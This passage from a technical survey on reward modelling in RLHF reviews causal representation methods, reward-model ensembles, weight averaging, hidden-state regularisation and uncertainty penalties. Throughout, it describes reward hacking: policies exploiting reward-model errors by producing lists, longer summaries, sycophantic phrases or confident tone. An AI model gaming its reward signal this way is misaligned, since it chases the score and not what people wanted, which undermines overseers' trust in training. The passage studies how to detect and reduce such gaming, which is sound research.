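The sycophancy test used questions in which the user suggests an answer. In the training data, "Yes, you are right." was added to 80% of the preferred responses when the user's suggestion was correct, and to 20% of the rejected responses when it was wrong. The test sets varied these proportions. A second test involved classifying shoe reviews as positive or negative, with training data in which positive reviews were associated with the topic of colour and negative ones with size. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on its worst test set.

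| Reward model | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on $\hat Z_C$ | 63% | 60% |
| Trained on BERT's representation | 47% | 31% |
| The same, with a penalty for depending on the spurious feature | 54% | 34% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The method was clearly more robust than the alternatives, though 60% is not far above chance. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all the autoencoder's factors, including the spurious ones, reached 55%, so most of the improvement over 31% came from the autoencoder rather than from separating the factors. Separation had a larger effect on the measured bias towards the two topics, which averaged 0.42 with all the factors and 0.15 with $\hat Z_C$ alone.

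The theorem doesn't explain these results either. If the two kinds of question are equally common, 80% of the training responses with the added phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness therefore depends on $S$, and a perfect application of the theorem would discard correctness. In the shoe reviews, sentiment depends on the topic in the same way. The experiments show that the method can reduce reliance on a named feature under conditions that the theorem doesn't cover.

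### A factored model without a stand-in

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the stand-in. Its model, CausalRM, splits a language model's hidden representation $h$ into a causal part $z^c$ with 128 coordinates and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$ with 512. A linear head computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. A decoder reconstructs $h$ from both parts, and KL terms limit how much information each part carries.

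A second head, the adversary, is trained to predict annotators' choices from $z^{nc}$. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. All the parts train together with the language model.

Their theorem is close to Ng and colleagues' first one, with environments in place of $S$. The environment, such as a user group or a source of prompts, may affect only the spurious factors, and the reward must depend on the causal factors in the same way in every environment. The theorem also requires the same variability condition, a learned $z^c$ whose distribution is identical in all environments, and enough information in $z^c$ to predict the reward as well as the full text would. The last requirement rules out the rotation by length, because computing the reward from the rotated factors also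 requires knowing the length.

But CausalRM's training data have no environment labels, and no term in the loss keeps $z^c$ the same across environments. The adversary doesn't either, because it removes information only from $z^{nc}$. In the correctness-and-length example, length predicts the annotators' choices well, so the adversary penalises any trace of length in $z^{nc}$. If the decoder still needs the length to reconstruct $h$, the loss is lowest when the length is stored in $z^c$, where the reward head can use it.

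#### What the experiments found

CausalRM was nevertheless more accurate than an ordinary reward model in all four groups of tests, which used base models with 7 billion parameters.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source as training | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other benchmarks | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, same source as training | 70.6% | 72.3% |
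| Dialogue, other benchmarks | 59.7% | 62.3% |

Policies trained against the two reward models differed more. On mathematics problems from the training sources, the policy trained with CausalRM gave the right final answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the one trained with the ordinary reward model. The best competing method reached 72.5%.

Yang and colleagues also changed only the final answer in a solution from right to wrong. CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases and the ordinary model's in 65%. This test gives more direct evidence than benchmark accuracy because the rest of the solution stays the same.

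In the sycophancy experiment, 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones began with an added stock phrase. On test pairs from the same source, where the phrase was equally common in both, the ordinary model was 11.4 points less accurate than a copy trained on clean data. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 3.3 points, while removing both KL terms lowered it by 24.6. Limiting the information in the representation seems to have mattered more than the adversary, although the two changes may interact. These results are useful, but the identifiability theorem does not explain them, because nothing in the training enforces its central condition.

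### Do texts meet the assumptions?

Both theorems that use a stand-in or environments require an invertible generating process, in which each combination of factors produces exactly one text and each text comes from only one combination. But a writer can express the same content in the same tone and at the same length in many ways, so the factors would have to include enough detail to determine every word. Texts are also discrete, so a small enough change in a continuous factor will usually leave the text unchanged, and the text then does not determine the factor's exact value.

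The theorem about annotators needs a weaker assumption, which is only that the text determines the factors. The text determines its own length and whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. It doesn't determine whether an answer about today's weather is correct, because that depends on when and where the user asked.

All these guarantees also assume an exact fit. A finite network trained on finite data only approximates the distribution of texts, and Nielsen and colleagues show that, for classifiers, very different representations can produce nearly identical output distributions. Ng and colleagues do not bound the error in $\hat Z_C$ when the fit is slightly off. Their $R^2$ of 0.83 comes from simulated data with a known generating process, and real text has no true factors to compare against.

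### Known factors with undetermined weights

Suppose the first stage works perfectly and recovers correctness and relevance without mixing in length or tone. If every training pair compares a correct, relevant response with a wrong, irrelevant one, the comparisons determine only the sum of the weights on correctness and relevance, as they did for correctness and length.

The scales of the factors affect how the optimiser divides that sum, and subspace identifiability does not determine those scales. Two developers could therefore recover the right factors and still learn different rewards from the same comparisons.

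Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call the missing condition latent positivity. It requires every combination of factor values, for the prompt and both responses, to have some chance of appearing in the data. To measure what happens when some combinations become rare, they used responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, which are scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and trained reward models on subsets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. The models were given only the texts and the preferences this reward produced.

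| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changed, while accuracy on pairs in which the scores tended to conflict fell by almost seven points. Those pairs were already harder, as the first row shows. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so an ordinary training set is already close to the third row. Every combination could still occur, so unlimited data would have identified the reward, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe the drop in accuracy as statistical.

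A second experiment entirely removed some combinations of prompt type and objective from the training data. The prompts came from people testing either how helpful or how harmless an assistant was, and reward models were trained to predict choices under both objectives. When each objective appeared in training only with its own type of prompt, three architectures all scored just under 55% on the swapped combinations, including one that used an adversary to remove information about the prompt type from the representation.

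All three models improved as more swapped examples were added to the training data, and the adversarial model did best, especially when such examples were scarce. A better representation can therefore help a reward model learn more from a few informative comparisons, but it doesn't remove the need to collect them.

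## Ensembles, weight averaging and regularisation

Collecting better comparisons takes annotators' time, so a developer may have to work with an existing dataset. Several methods keep the same data and change how the developer trains reward models or uses their scores. The most common is an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score every response. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates should get lower scores from the rest.

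### Combining the scores

Eisenstein and colleagues compared four rules for combining the ensemble members' scores into one reward: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
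| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The mean ranks B above A because of one very high score, while the other three rules rank A higher. The minimum is the most cautious rule, since a response does well only if every model scores it highly. But it also ranks C last because of one low score, although four of the five models give C their highest score.

For every rule except the mean, the developer must also first fix each prompt's free constant $C(x)$, as Eisenstein and colleagues do with a penalty on the sum of each pair's rewards. Otherwise the standard deviation, for example, would reflect arbitrary offsets between models as well as disagreement about the response.

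### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues grouped their reward models into ensembles of five. In some ensembles the members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and in others each member had its own pretraining seed. They used ensembles of 3-billion-parameter reward models for best-of-n selection of summaries, averaging the members' scores, and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the language model without selection.

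| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the aggregation rule. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum did worse overall, although the cautious rules did slightly better for summaries when the reward models were small.

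The judge in this test was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, as the judge. Ensembles again beat single reward models for summaries and for the assistant's replies. Using different pretraining seeds gave a significant further gain for summaries but not for the assistant's replies.

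Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n selection does. In some runs the larger reward model's score fell while the training reward was still rising. This happened most often with single reward models, in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, and with pretraining ensembles only when the members were the smallest size. PaLM 2 detected more declines than the larger reward model did, which suggests that a judge trained on the same data misses some of the damage.

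### Errors that every member shares

Even the pretraining ensembles failed to prevent some faults. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected replies alike. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, the share was about 50%, and it was about as high when three of the ensemble's members were each used alone. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer claims that could be false. Ensembles helped little on that task.

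In the correctness-and-length example, reward models that all store length at scale 2 score the long, wrong response above the short, correct one, so no rule for combining their scores can correct the error. Reward models with scales of 2 and 0.5 rank the two responses in opposite orders, which shows that one of them is wrong but not which one.

A short calculation shows how much averaging can achieve. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part $s$ that all the models share and a part $u_i$ of its own, with every part independent of the others. The average of $M$ models then has an error variance of

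$$\operatorname{Var}(s) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{M}.$$

If the two parts are equally large and a single model's error variance is 1, averaging five models reduces it to 0.6, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it only to 0.5. The disagreement between models depends only on the $u_i$, so it contains no information about $s$.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies trained on an ensemble of $n$ reward models. If the models' errors average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. If the models share a bias, the policy instead converges to the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

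Using different base models should make $s$ smaller but doesn't eliminate it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The reward was the average log probability that four language models assigned to "Yes" when judging a solution: the Qwen model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first but declined with longer training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The test used a plain average, so a more cautious rule might have helped.

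### Better results with synthetic labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels came from a gold reward model, here with 7 billion parameters. Each ensemble consisted of five smaller models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In half of the experiments, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They compared three ways of combining the five models' rewards, which were the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

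For best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the two cautious rules eliminated over-optimisation. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the final gold reward was higher than for a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

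Fine-tuning seeds produce the less diverse kind of ensemble, so diversity can't explain why these results are better. A more likely reason is that the gold model defines the true reward. If it and the smaller models all overrate lists, the experiment counts the lists as an improvement, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found such faults by examining the outputs. Randomly flipped labels are also less likely than a habit shared by many annotators to push every ensemble member towards the same feature, because the flips have no consistent direction.

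Model size and training length may also matter. Most of Coste and colleagues' results are for very small reward models, and Eisenstein and colleagues found cautious rules more useful at smaller sizes. Coste and colleagues usually trained each policy for 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence, which gives a policy more time to find the remaining errors.

### What agreement between models indicates

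Disagreement among ensemble members is a useful warning of error on familiar inputs. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate parts of the UltraFeedback dataset and sorted new comparisons by the variance of the five predictions. The ensemble chose the right response in 92.0% of the comparisons in the lowest-variance tenth and 59.4% of those in the highest. The variance was only moderately good at detecting individual errors. A randomly chosen error had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, and the highest-variance tenth contained only about a sixth of the errors.

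An ensemble's disagreement can also rise while its error falls. Formenti and colleagues trained one language model to write responses that resist disagreement and a second to write competing responses that provoke it. The average variance rose from 0.0051 to 0.0139, but the ensemble chose wrongly in 19.4% of the new comparisons, compared with 34.3% before this training. Perhaps many of the original pairs were nearly tied, so the models agreed on a slight preference for the wrong response.

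Agreement between reward models is weakest as evidence on responses far from the training data. Suppose five reward models are trained on data in which lists have at most five items and longer lists really are better, and each learns to add between 0.09 and 0.11 points per item. For a response with 30 items, they add between 2.7 and 3.3 points. The models nearly agree, and even the minimum is high, but no annotator has judged a list of that length, and people may well dislike it.

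Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same pattern. Ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the two options score about equally, but underestimated it far from the training examples. Optimisation raises scores, so it moves responses away from that boundary. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo dropout, which gets several predictions from one network by leaving dropout on during scoring, has the same weakness.

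Shared errors can also be too rare to show up in ordinary measures of the models' similarity. Suppose five reward models err independently on 20% of inputs, except for 1% of inputs on which they are all wrong. The correlation between any two models' errors is then only about 0.04. But all five are wrong together about 1% of the time, compared with 0.04% if their errors were fully independent, and a policy could learn to produce those inputs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof by Chen that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together.

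### The cost of an ensemble

An ensemble of five reward models requires five training runs, and scoring a response takes about five times the memory and computation that a single model needs. Giving each member its own pretraining seed means pretraining five language models, which few developers can afford.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three linear heads on one shared network instead of training three separate reward models. In reinforcement learning against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, this method matched the gold reward achieved with the full ensemble and clearly beat a single model. It needed one pass through the data, compared with three for the full ensemble.

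Linear heads on a shared representation can differ only in how they weight its features. If the representation is fixed, Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that all the heads converge towards the same maximum-margin direction when trained for long enough on the same pairs. Their rankings would then agree even on inputs where the data don't determine the ranking. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles made with low-rank adaptation, which also changes the layers below the head, were less prone to over-optimisation than ensembles of linear heads.

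### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, combine the weights of reward models instead of their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained language model, then average their weights into a single network. Training takes as much compute as training an ensemble, but scoring takes no more than with one reward model.

For linear heads on a fixed representation, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the scores. For entire networks it gives only an approximation, and only if the weights are close enough to one another. Shared pretraining keeps them close. Networks trained separately from scratch usually can't be averaged, partly because they may store the same feature in different units. Ramé and colleagues get some variety within this limit by varying the learning rate, dropout rate and data order, and by starting from different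 checkpoints of the same instruction-tuning run.

Their theory explains why averaging weights might be better than averaging scores. Suppose each training run learns a particular feature with probability $p$. Averaging scores over many runs gives the feature a strength proportional to $p$, since a fraction $p$ of the models use it. When weights are averaged instead, the averaged representation and the averaged head each keep a fraction $p$ of the feature, so its strength is proportional to $p^2$. A quirk that 20% of runs pick up therefore keeps 4% of its strength instead of 20%, while a feature that every run learns keeps all of it. The derivation assumes that features are orthogonal and that each run learns a feature either completely or not at all.

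An experiment with 25% of the training labels swapped supports this. The averaged network reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble did, and was slightly more accurate on summaries from other language models.

In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with a reward model made by averaging the weights of six models beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the comparison, so the test would not detect errors in its labels. Averaging ten models delayed over-optimisation further but did not raise peak performance. The ensemble used for comparison was limited to two models to save computation, and it did worse than a weight average of two.

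Weight averaging removes features that vary between runs, but it doesn't reveal the features that all runs share. Ramé and colleagues expect that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the average will too. The averaged network produces only one score, so it can't show where the models disagree. The models must also share pretraining, which excludes the most diverse combinations, such as a Llama-based model with a Gemma-based one. *UMM-RM* applies the same idea within one network by copying parts of it into several "experts" and merging their weights after training.

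### Regularising the hidden states

A new scalar head starts with random weights, and the first updates it sends to the layers below can distort what the language model learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this by keeping the original language model head next to the new one. Both heads use the same hidden representation, and training minimises

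$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. In the simplest version, the second trains the language model head to give the annotators' chosen responses a high probability. The representation therefore has to stay good enough for writing text while adapting to score it. Yang and colleagues call the result a generalizable reward model (GRM).

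Reward models trained from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model were tested on comparisons from the training source and from two other datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Training comparisons | Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
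| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 40,000 comparisons, GRM beat the ensemble on every test and needed only one reward model. With 400,000, GRM's advantage was smaller, and the ensemble was slightly ahead on MT-Bench. On RewardBench, the two were about equal for the Gemma model trained on 400,000 comparisons, but a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 40,000 improved from 68.2% to 78.3% with GRM and to 69.3% with an ensemble. Freezing the representation gave the lowest accuracy on all three datasets in the table, so some adaptation is necessary.

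GRM also delayed over-optimisation. When Mistral-based reward models were used to choose the best of up to 405 responses, the gold reward rose by about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with ordinary training. The gold reward came from another reward model, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

#### Preserving the base model's preferences

The regulariser preserves the starting representation whether or not its features suit the task. If a language model stores length at a large scale, keeping that scale may keep the reward model's bias towards length. Christian and colleagues found that published Llama and Gemma reward models, all of them GRMs, still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons. They did not train matching models without the regulariser, and they say that only more targeted experiments could show whether it caused the differences to persist.

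Despite its benchmark accuracy, GRM is also vulnerable to some spurious features. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs consisting of a good answer and an answer altered to get a high score. The models' average accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%. But when the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, a GRM based on Llama 3.2 3B scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs. The regulariser is probably not the cause, since a larger Llama-based model trained without it reached only 40%. A confident tone seems to raise the reward in both models.

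### Penalising uncertain rewards

A pessimistic reward subtracts an estimate of the model's uncertainty, $u$, from its score:

$$r_{\text{pess}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much expected reward the policy should give up to avoid uncertain responses. One version of the penalty uses an ensemble's standard deviation as $u$. If $u$ is large wherever the reward model overrates a response, the penalty removes the incentive to exploit the error. But the policy will also avoid good but unusual responses if $u$ is large for them.

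A single network can estimate its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts a mean and a spread for each reward instead of one number. During reinforcement learning, it calculates $u$ by comparing the distribution for each new response with those for other recent responses. This avoids training and running several networks, but the recent responses come from the policy being trained. If the policy drifts slowly, each response may look much like the ones before it, even if they are all far from the annotators' data.

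#### Calibrated bounds

*RewardUQ* (2026) sets out a common framework for such methods, in which a reward model outputs an upper and a lower bound as well as a score. A pessimistic policy would maximise the lower bound. The paper evaluates the methods on accuracy and on calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each response.

Calibration depends on the data used to check it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict quantiles of the reward, sets aside 20% of each training set for calibration, and uses the estimates in reinforcement learning. It compares its uncertainty estimates with those of ensembles, dropout and other methods by measuring performance on the half of the test examples to which each method assigns the lowest uncertainty. Both the calibration data and the test data come from existing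 datasets, so a bound that holds for 90% of such responses may hold for far fewer after the policy has changed. Some statistical methods correct for this by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, but they only work if the calibration data contains some similar examples.

#### Distance from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend estimates that explicitly represent how far an input is from the annotated data. For a linear head on a fixed representation, a standard one is

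$$u(d)^2 = d^{\top}\Big(I + \sum_i d_i d_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1} d,$$

where the $d_i$ are the difference vectors of the training pairs and $d$ is that of a new pair. The uncertainty is small if many training pairs differ in the same direction as the new one.

After 1,000 comparisons of long, correct responses with short, wrong ones, all with the difference vector (1, 1), the uncertainty about another such pair is 0.03. The uncertainty is 1.4 for a short, correct response compared with a long, wrong one, which has the difference vector (1, −1). The estimate shows which direction the comparisons don't cover without needing a second model that disagrees, so it would detect an error that every copy shares because they all use the same feature scale.

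An uncertainty estimate based on distance in the representation can't reflect features that the representation omits. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 comparisons, the data leave most directions uncovered, so many harmless responses will look uncertain. In practice, training also changes the representation, which changes the distances.

A response's distance from the training data and an ensemble's disagreement about it measure different things. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained by DPO with different values of $\beta$, the coefficient that keeps a policy near its starting point. A higher $\beta$ brought responses closer to the average hidden representation of the reward model's training data, yet the reward ensemble's uncertainty about them increased. The paper attributes this to the responses' low diversity. But distance from an average is a crude measure, because a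 response can be close to the average and still combine features in a way that no annotator has compared.
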